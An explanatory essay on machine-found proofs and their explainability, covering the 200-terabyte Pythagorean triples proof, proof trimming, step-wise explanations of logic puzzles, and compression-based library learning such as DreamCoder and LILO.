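Trusting the result is easier than understanding it. *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture* (2017) reports that a checker built with Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, also verified the proof. It notes that neither check formally proved that the formula expresses the question about numbers, but the program that writes the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can read it.

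Heule and colleagues also found a short reason for the cut-off, though it relies on facts with no known short proof. Once the colour of 2520 is chosen, the colours of 2,304 other numbers are the same in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7824. With one of the two choices, 5180 and 5865 are always red, while 625 and 7800 are always blue. But 5180² + 5865² = 7825², so 7825 would have to be blue, and 625² + 7800² = 7825², so it would also have to be red.

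Anyone can check both sums, but it is hard to show that the four numbers must have those colours. A proof of that would need only a few more steps to become a proof for 7,825, so if the theorem has no short proof, these facts don't have one either.

### A proof that people can follow

In September 2026, Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, published a proof of a few pages that every red-and-blue colouring of the whole numbers contains a one-coloured triple. It assumes that some colouring avoids them, and writes red as 1 and blue as −1. In every triple a, b, d, exactly two of the numbers then match. If c(a) is the colour of a, this means

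c(a)c(b) + c(a)c(d) + c(b)c(d) = −1

because the matching pair contributes 1 and each of the other pairs contributes −1. The proof continues in four steps:

1. Multiplying a triple by any number n gives another triple, as 3, 4, 5 gives 6, 8, 10. Leng therefore averages the equation over many values of n. The average of c(an)c(bn) measures how often two numbers in the ratio a to b match, and the three averages for a triple still add up to −1.
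2. Leng averages again, over a family of triples of the form 2MN, M² − N², M² + N². M is much larger than N, and both leave carefully chosen remainders on division by a large number.
3. Over this family, each of the three averages approaches a number that can't be negative. This step relies on theorems about multiplicative functions, many of them by Nikos Frantzikinakis and colleagues.
4. Three such numbers can't add up to −1, so the colouring doesn't exist.

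The proof gives a reason that covers all colourings. To avoid one-coloured triples, two of the three pairs in every triple must differ in colour, but Leng's family contains too many pairs of the same colour for that. The argument does not extend to three colours, because all three numbers in a triple could then have different colours and the equation would no longer hold. The problem is still open for three or more colours.

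OpenAI's ChatGPT 6.0 Astra Ultra found the argument. Leng first asked it to solve the problem for any finite number of colours, and gave it an unpublished manuscript with partial progress. After ten hours it had neither a proof nor a disproof. Leng then asked for a new proof for two colours, and rewrote the result in more detail. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Wesley independently found another proof using linear algebra and counting.

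Leng's proof doesn't give the number 7,825 or any other cut-off. For the exact cut-off, the 200-terabyte computation is still the only known proof.

### Trimming a proof

A solver's record includes a lot of work that turned out not to matter, and a checker can find and remove it. Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, use a smaller colouring problem that makes this easier to see. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with a + b = c share a colour. There are 16 such sums, and no colouring works. Suppose 1 is blue and both 3 and 5 are red:

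- 8 must be blue, because 3 + 5 = 8.
- 7 must be red, because 1 + 7 = 8.
- 9 must be red, because 1 + 8 = 9.
- 2 must be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.
- 6 must be red, because 2 + 6 = 8.
- Now 3, 6 and 9 are all red, but 3 + 6 = 9.

The contradiction depends on the colours of 6 and 9. Those depend on 2 and 8, which depend on the starting colours. Nothing depends on 7, so that step can go. A checker trims a full proof in the same way:

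1. It starts at the last line, where the contradiction appears, and marks the clauses that produce it.
2. It moves back one line. If the clause there has no mark, the checker deletes it. If it has one, the checker verifies the clause and marks the earlier clauses that this required.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the original conditions. Those with marks form an unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that has no solution even without the rest.

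Two more cases complete the proof for the numbers 1 to 9, since swapping the colours covers the cases where 1 is red. The three cases use 14 of the 16 sums, all except 1 + 7 = 8 and 4 + 5 = 9. This core isn't necessarily minimal, because a different proof might need fewer sums.

Programs can also rewrite the steps that remain. The program in *Resolution Proof Transformation for Compression and Interpolation* (Rollini, Bruttomesso and colleagues, 2013) examines two consecutive resolution steps at a time. If an earlier clause implies the result of both steps, the program replaces them with that clause. The replacement may lack a variable that a later step was supposed to eliminate. The program can then remove that step too, so one small change can shorten a long stretch of the proof.

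How much a core helps a reader depends on the problem. Heule and Kullmann note that the cores of colouring problems are usually large and give little insight. Cores in hardware verification are often small, and can show an engineer that large parts of a chip don't affect a safety property.

### Colouring the plane

Trimming was more useful in a geometric problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four aren't enough. He built a graph of 1,581 points, with lines connecting points one unit apart, that can't be coloured with four colours unless two connected points share one.

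Marijn Heule turned the claim that four colours are enough for this graph into a SAT problem, with one clause for each point requiring it to have a colour. If a point's clause wasn't in the core, the set of clauses used in the refutation, Heule could delete that point. Heule then ran the solver on the smaller graph and trimmed the new proof. By repeating this and combining it with other ways of building graphs, Heule reached 553 points in 2018. Further work by Heule and Jaan Parts brought the number down to 510 and then 509. Heule's *Brute trust* describes this work along with the Pythagorean triples proof and an even larger proof, of about two petabytes, for another colouring problem.

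A smaller graph is easier to draw and study, but 509 points still have far too many colourings for a person to check. De Grey's original argument was easier to follow because it had an intermediate concept. He took a regular hexagon with its centre point and considered whether three of these seven points, all equally far apart, had the same colour. One part of the construction contains 52 such hexagons, at least one of which must have a one-coloured trio. Another part makes such a trio impossible. A person could follow this plan, although de Grey needed a program to check the second part.

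In 2020 Parts published a proof that four colours aren't enough, which a person can verify without a computer. Readers couldn't do this with the trimmed graphs. Trimming can even make a proof harder to check by hand, because it may remove points that make a graph symmetrical, and symmetry lets a person deal with many cases at once.

Algebra can also replace many cases with one. Chang, De Loera and Wesley used a SAT solver to prove a formula for the smallest n at which every three-colouring of the numbers 1 to n must contain a one-coloured solution of x + (k − 1)y = z. Their proof uses polynomials in k instead of particular numbers, so it covers every k at once. For example, x = 1, y = k + 1 and z = k² solve the equation for every k. Their proof used 685 polynomials, and *A 33-polynomial proof of a three-color Rado number formula* (2026) reduces this to 33.

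### The Erdős discrepancy problem

The Erdős discrepancy problem has a similar history to the Pythagorean triples problem. In 2014, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa produced a machine proof that in any sequence of 1,161 terms, each +1 or −1, there is some d for which the running total of every d-th term goes outside the range −2 to +2. Published sizes for the proof range from about one gigabyte to 13 gigabytes, the size of the first version. In 2015, Terence Tao proved that for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, no fixed range contains all of these running totals.

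Tao built on a result from Polymath5, an online collaboration. The result was that if any sequence kept its totals within a fixed range, then so, on average, would sequences in which the term at position m × n is the product of the terms at positions m and n. (The terms of these sequences can be complex numbers of size 1.) In such a sequence, adding every d-th term gives an ordinary running total multiplied by the term at position d, so the totals have the same size for every d and the proof doesn't have to treat each d separately.

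Tao then considered two possibilities. If the sequence doesn't resemble a repeating pattern, nearby terms are almost unrelated, and the running total drifts away from zero as it would with coin tosses. If it does resemble one, the total can grow much more slowly, but it still grows.

In a simple example of slow growth, the sequence has +1 at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and −1 at positions 2, 5, 8 and so on. Position 3n has the same value as position n. The running total after n terms equals the number of 1s when n is written in base 3. It first reaches 3 at position 13, which is 111 in base 3, and eventually passes any limit.

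A reader of Tao's proof can understand why even a carefully designed sequence must eventually fail. But the proof can't explain the cut-off at 1,161, because it relies on averages over very long stretches. The cut-off depends on how particular subsequences interfere with one another, and only the machine proof covers them all.

### Backdoor variables

Many formulas from industry are much easier to solve than their size suggests. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman attributed this to backdoor variables, which Selman's hypothesis later relied on.

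Their definition starts with a fast, simple solver that is allowed to give up. A set of variables is a backdoor if some setting of them lets this solver find a solution to the rest of the formula. It is a strong backdoor if the solver can settle the rest of the formula for every setting. Williams, Gomes and Selman found small backdoors in several practical problems:

| Problem | Variables | Backdoor |
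|---|---|---|
| Planning deliveries | 6,783 | 12 |
| Designing an adder circuit | 8,704 | 53 |
| Verifying a processor | 7,736 | 23 |
| Completing a Latin square | 1,597 | 15 |

The 12 variables in the delivery problem have only 4,096 settings, so anyone who knows which variables they are has nearly solved the problem. This is good evidence that a small part of a large formula can control the rest. However, these formulas all have solutions, which are easy to check anyway. Explaining why a formula has no solution would require a strong backdoor.

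The million cubes in the triples proof each took about two minutes of further splitting and solving on average, so they don't form a strong backdoor for a simple solver. Heule and Kullmann say the triples formula resembles a random one, with no symmetry except the exchange of the two colours. The formula may have no small controlling structure.

### Truths without a short reason

Heule and Kullmann argue that some results may have no proof short enough for people to understand, and that they are still worth knowing. When a proof shows that a railway system is safe, for example, they consider knowledge more important than understanding, as long as people can trust the answer. They call a short statement "alien" if its only proofs are very long, and they distinguish several degrees:

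| Class | What the proof requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | An argument on paper | Schur's theorem, that a + b = c has a one-coloured solution in every colouring with finitely many colours |
| Weakly human | Cases that people design and a computer checks | The four-colour theorem for maps, with several hundred cases |
| Weakly alien | Far more cases, which plain brute force can handle | Every Sudoku with one solution has at least 17 clues, after 5,472,730,538 cases |
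| Alien | A clever solver, because plain brute force would take too long | The Erdős cut-off at 1,161 |
| Strongly alien | The same, for a general statement with no other proof | One-coloured Pythagorean triples with two colours, as of 2017 |
| Extra alien | More computation than anyone could ever do | Possibly the triples problem with three colours |

They found that three colours are enough for the numbers up to 10 million, so any cut-off would be higher than that.

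The new proofs have already changed one entry in Heule and Kullmann's classification. They wrote that if somebody found a mathematical proof of the two-colour theorem, only the exact cut-off would remain alien, as had happened with the Erdős problem. Leng's proof is consistent with what they wrote, but it also shows that a result can look strongly alien only because nobody has found the right argument yet. Heule and Kullmann were more confident that the cut-off at 7,825 would never have a short proof, and so far nobody has found one.

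Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before this one. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko claimed that a proof must be something a person can survey, and that accepting the four-colour theorem because a computer had checked it made the theorem partly an experimental result. Paul Teller replied the next year that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, not part of what makes it a proof. Heule and Kullmann are closer to Teller, since they hold that a proof's size hardly affects how certain its conclusion is.

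Marc Lange's 2010 work on mathematical coincidences bears more directly on whether there is a reason to find. One example concerns the numbers made by typing the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards, such as 123321 or 159951. All 16 of these numbers are divisible by 37. Checking each one proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. The common explanation is that the digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so each number is 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37. For Lange, a true coincidence is a fact whose cases have no such common explanation.

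Neither a list of 16 successful divisions nor a list of a million refuted cubes shows whether such an explanation exists. The cut-off at 7,825 may be a coincidence in Lange's sense, but nobody has proved this.

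## Logic puzzles: explaining a solution one step at a time

The cut-off at 7,825 may have no short explanation, but a magazine logic puzzle nearly always has one, because its author meant people to solve it by reasoning. A solver returns only the completed grid, which doesn't show someone who is stuck how the answers follow from the clues.

In *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) developed a way to turn such a grid into a sequence of small deductions. Their main example is a puzzle about four diners and their pasta. Someone who couldn't solve it had sent it to them, wondering whether it was correct.

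### What a step contains

The pasta puzzle asks who ate which pasta, with which sauce and at what price. Besides its clues, every such puzzle has two kinds of built-in rule. First, each item goes with exactly one item of every other type, so if farfalle came with arrabiata sauce, it came with no other sauce. Second, two items that go with the same third item also go with each other, so if Angie chose arrabiata and arrabiata came with farfalle, Angie ate farfalle.

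A step consists of some known facts E, some clues and rules S, and the new facts N that follow from them. Nothing in E or S may be superfluous. The program looks for the cheapest step, adds its new facts to the known ones, and repeats this until the grid is full. The cost of a step is

cost = base + |E| + 5 × |S|

where |E| is the number of known facts and |S| the number of clues and rules. The base is 0 for a single built-in rule, 100 for several built-in rules together, and 100 per clue if the step uses any clues. Crossing out the other sauces for farfalle takes one fact and one rule, so it costs 6. The program therefore does everything it can with single built-in rules before it turns to a clue. Bogaerts and colleagues chose these numbers to fit their own observations about which steps are easy.

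The method works the same way however the solver found the solution. Its steps are valid reasons for the answer, but they aren't a faithful account of what the solver did.

### Finding the cheapest step

To explain a fact, the program adds the fact's denial to the rules and known facts, which makes the whole set contradictory. Any minimal unsatisfiable subset of that set gives an explanation step with nothing superfluous. The original program found one such subset at a time, with no guarantee that it was the one rated easiest. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) showed how to find the one rated easiest, called an optimal unsatisfiable subset.

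Their small example becomes another dinner party if guests replace the symbols. It has four rules, with these costs:

1. If Ann and Ben both come, Cal comes (60).
2. If Ann comes without Ben, Cal comes (60).
3. Ann comes (100).
4. Ben and Cal do not both come (100).

The only solution is that Ann and Cal come and Ben doesn't. There are three facts to explain, so there are three denials: "Ann doesn't come", "Ben comes" and "Cal doesn't come". Each denial or known fact costs 1. The program then works as follows:

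1. It picks the cheapest candidate, which must contain exactly one denial and at least one statement from every list collected so far. At the start there are no lists.
2. It asks a SAT solver whether all the statements in the candidate can be true together. If they can't, the candidate is the cheapest step.
3. If they can, it takes the solver's solution, lists all the statements that this solution breaks, and returns to stage 1.

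All the statements missing from a list are true together in some solution, so a contradiction has to include at least one statement from the list. The lists therefore never rule out a real contradiction, and the first contradictory candidate must be the cheapest. One possible run goes like this:

| Candidate | Cost | Who comes in the solver's solution | Statements this breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cal doesn't come" | 1 | Nobody | Rule 3, "Ben comes" |
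| "Ben comes" | 1 | Everybody | Rule 4, "Ann doesn't come", "Cal doesn't come" |
| "Ben comes", rule 4 | 101 | Ben | Rule 3 |
| "Cal doesn't come", rule 3 | 101 | Ann | Rule 2, "Ann doesn't come", "Ben comes" |
| "Ann doesn't come", rule 3 | 101 | No solution | |

The first step is therefore that Ann comes, by rule 3. For the second step, "Ann comes" is a known fact, and two facts are left to explain:

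- Cal comes. This needs rules 1 and 2, the fact about Ann and the denial, so it costs 60 + 60 + 1 + 1 = 122. Cal comes whether or not Ben does.
- Ben doesn't come. This needs rules 1 and 4, the fact about Ann and the denial, so it costs 60 + 100 + 1 + 1 = 162. If Ben came, Cal would come too, which rule 4 forbids.

The program picks Cal. Once it has established that Cal comes, it can exclude Ben with rule 4 alone, which gives a score of 102 instead of 162. It can also reuse its lists from one step to the next. In Gamba and colleagues' own run, this cut the second step from five rounds to two.

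Finding the simplest step is hard in theory as well as in practice. It means deciding whether some simple enough set of statements exists such that every way of filling in the puzzle breaks at least one of them. This resembles a game with one move each, in which the first player picks a set of statements and the second tries to fill in the puzzle without breaking any of them. Gamba and colleagues show that the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP.

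### Real puzzles

Bogaerts and colleagues tested the original method on nine puzzles from a booklet and on the pasta puzzle. The pasta puzzle took 83 steps and the others took 110 to 122. Between 75% and 85% of the steps in each puzzle used a single built-in rule, and no step needed two clues at once. The average step used fewer than two known facts. A reader can therefore skim most of the sequence and focus on the 15% to 23% of steps that involve a clue.

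The original program took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain one puzzle. The 2023 version, which used somewhat different costs, took 23 to 137 seconds for the booklet puzzles and 286 seconds for the pasta puzzle. Gamba and colleagues also tried it on a collection of 403 puzzles, including many Sudokus. The best version finished 311 of them within an hour each. For the other 92, it had explained about half of the facts on average when time ran out.

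Some steps are hard to follow even when they are as small as possible. In the pasta puzzle, one clue says that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. The program combined this clue with the known facts that Damon didn't eat farfalle and that neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16 to derive that farfalle doesn't cost $8.

For steps like this, Bogaerts and colleagues added nested explanations, which assume the opposite of the conclusion and derive a contradiction in smaller steps:

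1. Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon didn't eat it, so Damon didn't pay $8.
2. Farfalle doesn't cost $16, and neither do capellini and tagliolini, so rotini does.
3. By the clue, Damon paid $8, since $24 isn't one of the prices. This contradicts the first step.

Each nested step must have a lower difficulty score than the step it explains. The program found a nested explanation for every step that combined a clue with built-in rules, and these explanations averaged two to four steps. Nesting is useful because it lets readers choose how much detail they want, but Bogaerts and colleagues measured only difficulty scores and running times and didn't test whether readers understood more.

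### Is the cheapest step the clearest?

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) uses a Sudoku example to show that the smallest step may not be the clearest. Either of two steps can explain why a cell contains a 6. One uses four filled cells and three rules, seven items in all. The other uses eight filled cells and one rule, nine in all, but is easier to follow because 6 is the only digit left.

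This objection applies to counting items equally, but not to weighting them. Gamba and colleagues give each Sudoku rule a weight of 60 and each fact a weight of 1, so the clearer step totals 68 and the other 184, leaving out the denial. Choosing the weights is difficult, and the right ones may differ between readers.

Foschini and colleagues tried to learn them. Their program shows a person two explanations and asks which is better. It describes each explanation by counts of the different kinds of facts and rules, then adjusts the price of each kind to fit the person's choice. In a study with 30 people, each person then compared the explanations chosen by their learned prices with the smallest ones:

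| Training choices | Share of comparisons in which people picked the learned explanation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% |
| 50 | 72.6% |

After ten choices, people still picked the smallest step more often (52.2%), so the method needs more than ten choices to do better. The results after more choices are good evidence that people don't simply want the fewest items. But the study didn't compare learned weights with sensible weights set by hand, and it measured what people preferred, not what they could do afterwards.

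A sum of weights also can't capture everything that makes a step clear. Bogaerts and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes listed several possibilities that were false where a person would have mentioned the one that was true. They also found that leaving out redundant rules could make a nested explanation harder, because the program then had to combine the remaining rules in one difficult step instead of taking several easy ones.

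### Leaving details out or grouping them

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, February 2026) reports a more relevant test, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases. They classified flowers, mushrooms and cacti using rules they had to work out from examples.

For flowers, the rule was that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud. The researchers simplified explanations in two ways:

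- Removal leaves out a detail that makes no difference. If all the flowers in a collection have spiky leaves, the explanation needn't mention them.
- Clustering replaces several details with one. "Water" and "mud" become "water or mud", because both lead to the same conclusion.

Either change is allowed if the simplified rules give the same answers for every case in a chosen collection. Clustering is a modest form of abstraction, though it doesn't name the new concept. Removal is safe only within the collection, since someone who has never heard about spiky leaves will misclassify a smooth-leaved flower. In the experiment, the collection included the test cases, so removal never caused this kind of mistake.

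For each type of organism, participants saw two positive examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, recruited online, but its four groups add up to 97: 19 people received full explanations, 19 received clustered ones, 15 received explanations with details removed, and 44 received explanations with both changes.

People who saw clustered explanations were more accurate than those who saw full ones (p = 0.009), and so were people who saw explanations that combined clustering and removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The evidence for clustering is weaker than these p-values suggest, because they don't seem to be corrected for the six possible comparisons between four groups. Multiplying each by six, a standard correction, puts both above 0.05.

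Only the group with both changes answered significantly faster than the group with full explanations (p = 0.018). It was also faster than the group with clustering alone, so Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removal. That is plausible, but the 15 people who had removal alone were not significantly faster. Neither change significantly affected people's confidence or how useful they found the explanations, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

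### Which step is the reason?

Someone who asks why a puzzle has a certain solution may want one main reason instead of 110 steps. Logic alone doesn't determine which reason is the main one, because every clue may be necessary. Kardeş and DeDeo propose in *Explaining Necessary Truths* (2025) that people find such reasons while searching for the answer.

Their example is a SAT problem with four variables and six clauses. Two of the clauses are x₃ ∨ x₄ and x₃ ∨ ¬x₄, so x₃ must be true whatever x₄ is. It follows that x₁ is true and that x₂ and x₄ are false. A proof could start from any of the four variables, but x₃ seems like the reason because it makes the rest of the problem easy.

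If there is no such shortcut, the solver has to guess, reach a contradiction and go back. The corrected guess can then serve as the reason, for example that x₄ must be false because making it true leads to a contradiction. This reason is faithful to the search, but it depends partly on where the solver started. Guessing a different variable first would give a different reason for the same solution.

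Kardeş and DeDeo used the language model GPT-4o to simulate all their subjects instead of testing this on people. The model solved small puzzles about 32,000 times, each time naming one variable as the main reason. Random choice would pick any given variable 25% of the time.

| Possible reason | Named when available | Named when no other reason competed |
|---|---|---|
| A clause that fixes one variable by itself | 52% | 68% |
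| Two clauses that together fix one variable | 35% | 50% |
| A wrong guess that the model had corrected | 36% | 38% |

The model was also more likely to name a variable that appeared in many clauses. These results fit the theory, but the prompt told GPT-4o to track its wrong assumptions, which may have made it more likely to mention them. Kardeş and DeDeo say the experiment shows only that the theory can be tested, and isn't evidence about people.

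If people do look for simplifying steps, a step-by-step explanation should point out those steps. Bogaerts and colleagues found that later in a puzzle, a difficult step often made a series of easy ones possible. A reader who knew which difficult steps did this would better understand how the solution works than one who only read the steps in order.

### When a proof needs millions of steps

Choosing the easiest step each time doesn't guarantee the best sequence, so in 2023 a team including Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns published a method for simplifying a whole sequence. It also works for problems with no solution. But it calls a solver repeatedly, and when there is no solution it has far more facts to choose from, because any statement about any variable can be a step towards the contradiction.

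Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, start from the proof that a solver has already produced. They trim it, replace the solver's internal conditions with the rules the user wrote, and keep only the lines that state a fact about a single variable. If a later line relied on a deleted one, it takes over the deleted line's reasons. The program can then look for a smaller set of reasons for each remaining line. On 100 Sudokus with no solution, the averages were:

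| Method | Steps | Rules in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Converted proof, trimmed only | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Converted proof with new reasons for each line | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| 2023 method | 37.2 | 1.2 |

Trimming alone was about 100 times as fast as the 2023 method, and even the slowest version of the new approach was at least ten times as fast. The explanations were worse for Sudoku, but for scheduling problems the version that looked for new reasons nearly matched the older method, averaging 2.2 steps compared with 2.1.

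Greater speed doesn't help a reader with a very long sequence. A reader who spends ten seconds on each step needs about 18 minutes for 110 steps, but nearly four months without a break for a million. The triples proof has a million cases before the solver splits them further, and each case would need its own sequence.

Restricting steps to facts about single variables is also a problem. Much of a long proof consists of statements such as "this or that is true", and deleting them moves their reasons into later steps. In the pigeonhole problem, even proving that pigeon A isn't in hole 1 requires showing that the remaining pigeons don't fit in the remaining holes, which is the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. That step is therefore nearly as hard as the original problem.

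Cook's short proof avoids this by defining new variables, but Bleukx and colleagues delete every line that concludes something about a variable the user didn't define, because the user wouldn't know what that variable means. They recognise that extra variables could shorten explanations, but say it is an open problem how to include them in a form that users understand.

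## Proof and program libraries: finding reusable ideas by compression

In most cases so far, a person supplied the useful concept. Kopec suggested how to divide up the rook ending, and Cook thought of moving one pigeon. Researchers have also tried to find such concepts automatically, by looking for patterns that make a large collection of solutions shorter. They hypothesise that a pattern that shortens many solutions is a useful concept, because it captures something the solutions have in common.

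Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, apply this idea to all of mathematics. They argue that the mathematics that people discover and value is the part that nested definitions can compress. Their simplest example is writing numbers. Someone who has only the symbol 1 must write it 999,999 times to represent the number 999,999. With extra symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, 54 symbols are enough, nine of each kind.

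A few names shorten descriptions a lot here because the order of the ones doesn't matter, but they help much less when it does. There are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 plus and minus signs, but only 10¹⁵ five-word phrases from a vocabulary of 1,000, so hardly any of the sequences can be described by such a phrase. If a search record is like most of these sequences, no library will shorten it much.

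Aksenov and colleagues tested their idea on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Its entries are about equally long at every level of nesting, but the longest would take roughly 10¹⁰⁴ symbols to write out in full. This shows how heavily mathematicians rely on nested definitions. But an unreadable library could also compress well, since the written-out length would double at each level if every entry used two from the level below. The result therefore doesn't show that people understand whatever compresses well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) still proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for compressible areas, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

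### What a definition costs and saves

Suppose a text-editing program must recognise vowels. It can use the pattern "a or (e or (i or (o or u)))", which has nine symbols (five letters and four "or"s). Six programs that each write out this pattern use 54 symbols. If a library defines "vowel" once, the definition takes nine symbols and the six uses take one each, for a total of 15. With only one program, the definition would raise the total from nine symbols to ten.

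Programs that learn libraries make this trade-off for every possible definition at once. They try to minimise

total length = length of the library + length of all the solutions, rewritten using the library

This is a description-length objective. The first term discourages adding functions that few solutions need, and the second rewards functions that many solutions share.

Many programs measure length in bits instead of symbols. A choice with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so choosing one of 16 equally likely functions takes 4 bits and choosing one of 32 takes 5. Every choice therefore takes slightly more bits with a larger library, even when a solution doesn't use the new functions.

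### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, used this objective in a program that learns to write other programs. Each task consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. DreamCoder repeats three phases:

1. Wake. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most likely. It keeps up to five solutions per task, preferring short ones.
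2. Abstraction. It rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways, looks for parts they share, and adds the part that reduces the total length most to the library. It continues until no addition helps.
3. Dreaming. It combines library functions at random to create new tasks, solves them, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training uses these invented tasks and half uses real ones.

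In one experiment, DreamCoder started with recursion and a few basic list operations. It solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Each solution contained its own code to stop if the list was empty, and otherwise change the first number and repeat with the rest. DreamCoder rewrote the solutions so that they differed only in the change they made to each number, and turned the part they shared into a new function. Programmers call this function "map", and it can apply any change to every item in a list.

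The shared part was hard to find because the original solutions didn't contain it in the same form. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them, even with a limit on the number of rewriting steps. DreamCoder represented all these rewrites in a structure with about a million nodes that took minutes to compute.

Later functions build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned a function that keeps only the items that pass a test, used it to find the largest number in a list, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same solution written with only the original functions has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

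The difference is so large because the number of programs to try grows roughly as (number of functions)^(number of calls). With 10 functions and 32 calls, there are 10³² programs to try, compared with about 24 million for 30 functions and five calls. The neural network reduces the work further by ruling out functions unlikely to help.

DreamCoder also did well on tasks it hadn't seen. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes each, and afterwards 79.6%. Ellis and colleagues also tried versions that stored whole solutions in the library instead of compressing them. The full version solved more new tasks in every area they tested, which is good evidence that the shared parts are more useful than stored solutions.

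That evidence is about the program's own performance. A person can follow the five-call solution only if they know what "nth largest" means, and DreamCoder didn't name its functions. Ellis and colleagues worked out what the functions did and labelled them.

### Stitch and LILO

In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried to make learned libraries faster to build and easier to read. DreamCoder could take more than two months of processor time to learn a single area, and people had to know lambda calculus, a notation for functions, to read its libraries.

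LILO replaces DreamCoder's compression method with Stitch, which Bowers and colleagues had published earlier that year. Stitch uses branch-and-bound search. It starts with patterns that are mostly blank and fills in the blanks one at a time. It drops a pattern, along with all its completions, if even the best completion would save less than a pattern it has already found. This search made compression 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as in DreamCoder, so LILO can rebuild its whole library in every round and discard functions that no longer help.

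LILO also uses language models to search for solutions and to name functions. Stitch gives functions names like "fn_42". LILO prompts a language model with the function and examples of its use to generate a name and a description. For fn_42, the vowel pattern, the model generated the name "vowel_regex" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Later prompts included this name, which helped the model interpret "not vowel_regex" as a consonant and name another function "replace_consonant_with_substring".

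Grand and colleagues tested several versions on new tasks, with three runs of each. The percentages are averages:

| Version | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| With unnamed library functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| With named library functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
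| Full LILO, with named functions and systematic search | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

The language model did worse with the unnamed functions, even though they had shortened its example solutions. Naming the functions recovered some of the loss in two areas. A good compression can therefore be a bad explanation, at least for a reader that relies on names. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and a newer one might do better with meaningless names like "fn_42".

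The full version of LILO did best, but on the first two kinds of task it barely beat a language model with systematic search and no library. Its lead was larger on drawing tasks, but its results there had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. The libraries look more valuable in a separate test, where Grand and colleagues gave them to a search program that had no help from language. It solved 64.3% of text-editing tasks with LILO's library, 41.6% with DreamCoder's and 22.0% without either library. For drawing, the figures were 41.1%, 30.6% and 0.9%.

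Names and descriptions can also mislead. The model named two functions for drawing polygons after their method, a repeated move and turn, without mentioning polygons. It also described one of them as doubling a length that stayed the same. Someone who trusted this description would make wrong predictions, although the function was correct.

### Storing proofs as grammars

Proofs contain repeated patterns too. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (Wernhard and Zombori, 2025) studies Metamath, a computer language for proofs whose main database contains about 44,000 theorems. Once every lemma is replaced by its proof, these proofs use only two rules. The more important one is detachment, which derives B from "A implies B" and A. If x is a proof of "A implies B" and y is a proof of A, then D(x, y) is a proof of B.

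A full proof is therefore a tree with axioms at the ends of its branches. Let K be the axiom "A implies (B implies A)", and take this proof:

D(K, D(K, D(D(K, K), D(K, K))))

The proof D(K, D(K, D(D(K, K), D(K, K)))) has five steps, each written as a D and linked to the two proofs it uses, which makes ten links. The part D(K, K) occurs twice. A grammar can store it once as a rule, p → D(K, K), and write the proof as D(K, D(K, D(p, p))). This leaves eight links, two in the rule and six in the proof.

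Rules can also have blanks, such as V in q(V) → D(K, V). With this rule, p becomes q(K) and the whole proof becomes q(q(D(p, p))), for a total of seven links. In this representation every lemma is a rule, and the whole database is one large grammar. Without the grammar, half of the theorems in the main part of the database would need about 3 × 10⁵⁴ links or more, because their proofs would have to be written out in full.

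For a pattern without blanks, the saving is

saving = (number of uses − 1) × size

Writing out a 20-step pattern five times takes 100 steps. Stating it once as a lemma takes 20, which saves 80. Blanks in the pattern reduce the saving, because they have to be filled in at each use. The saving is then uses × (size − blanks) − size, where size is the number of links in the pattern. A 20-link pattern with two blanks that occurs five times saves 5 × (20 − 2) − 20 = 70.

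Wernhard and Zombori's program finds patterns by naming the most frequent pair of neighbouring steps and replacing every occurrence with that name. It repeats this to build longer patterns from shorter ones, then removes names that don't reduce the total size. Further stages merge rules that prove the same thing.

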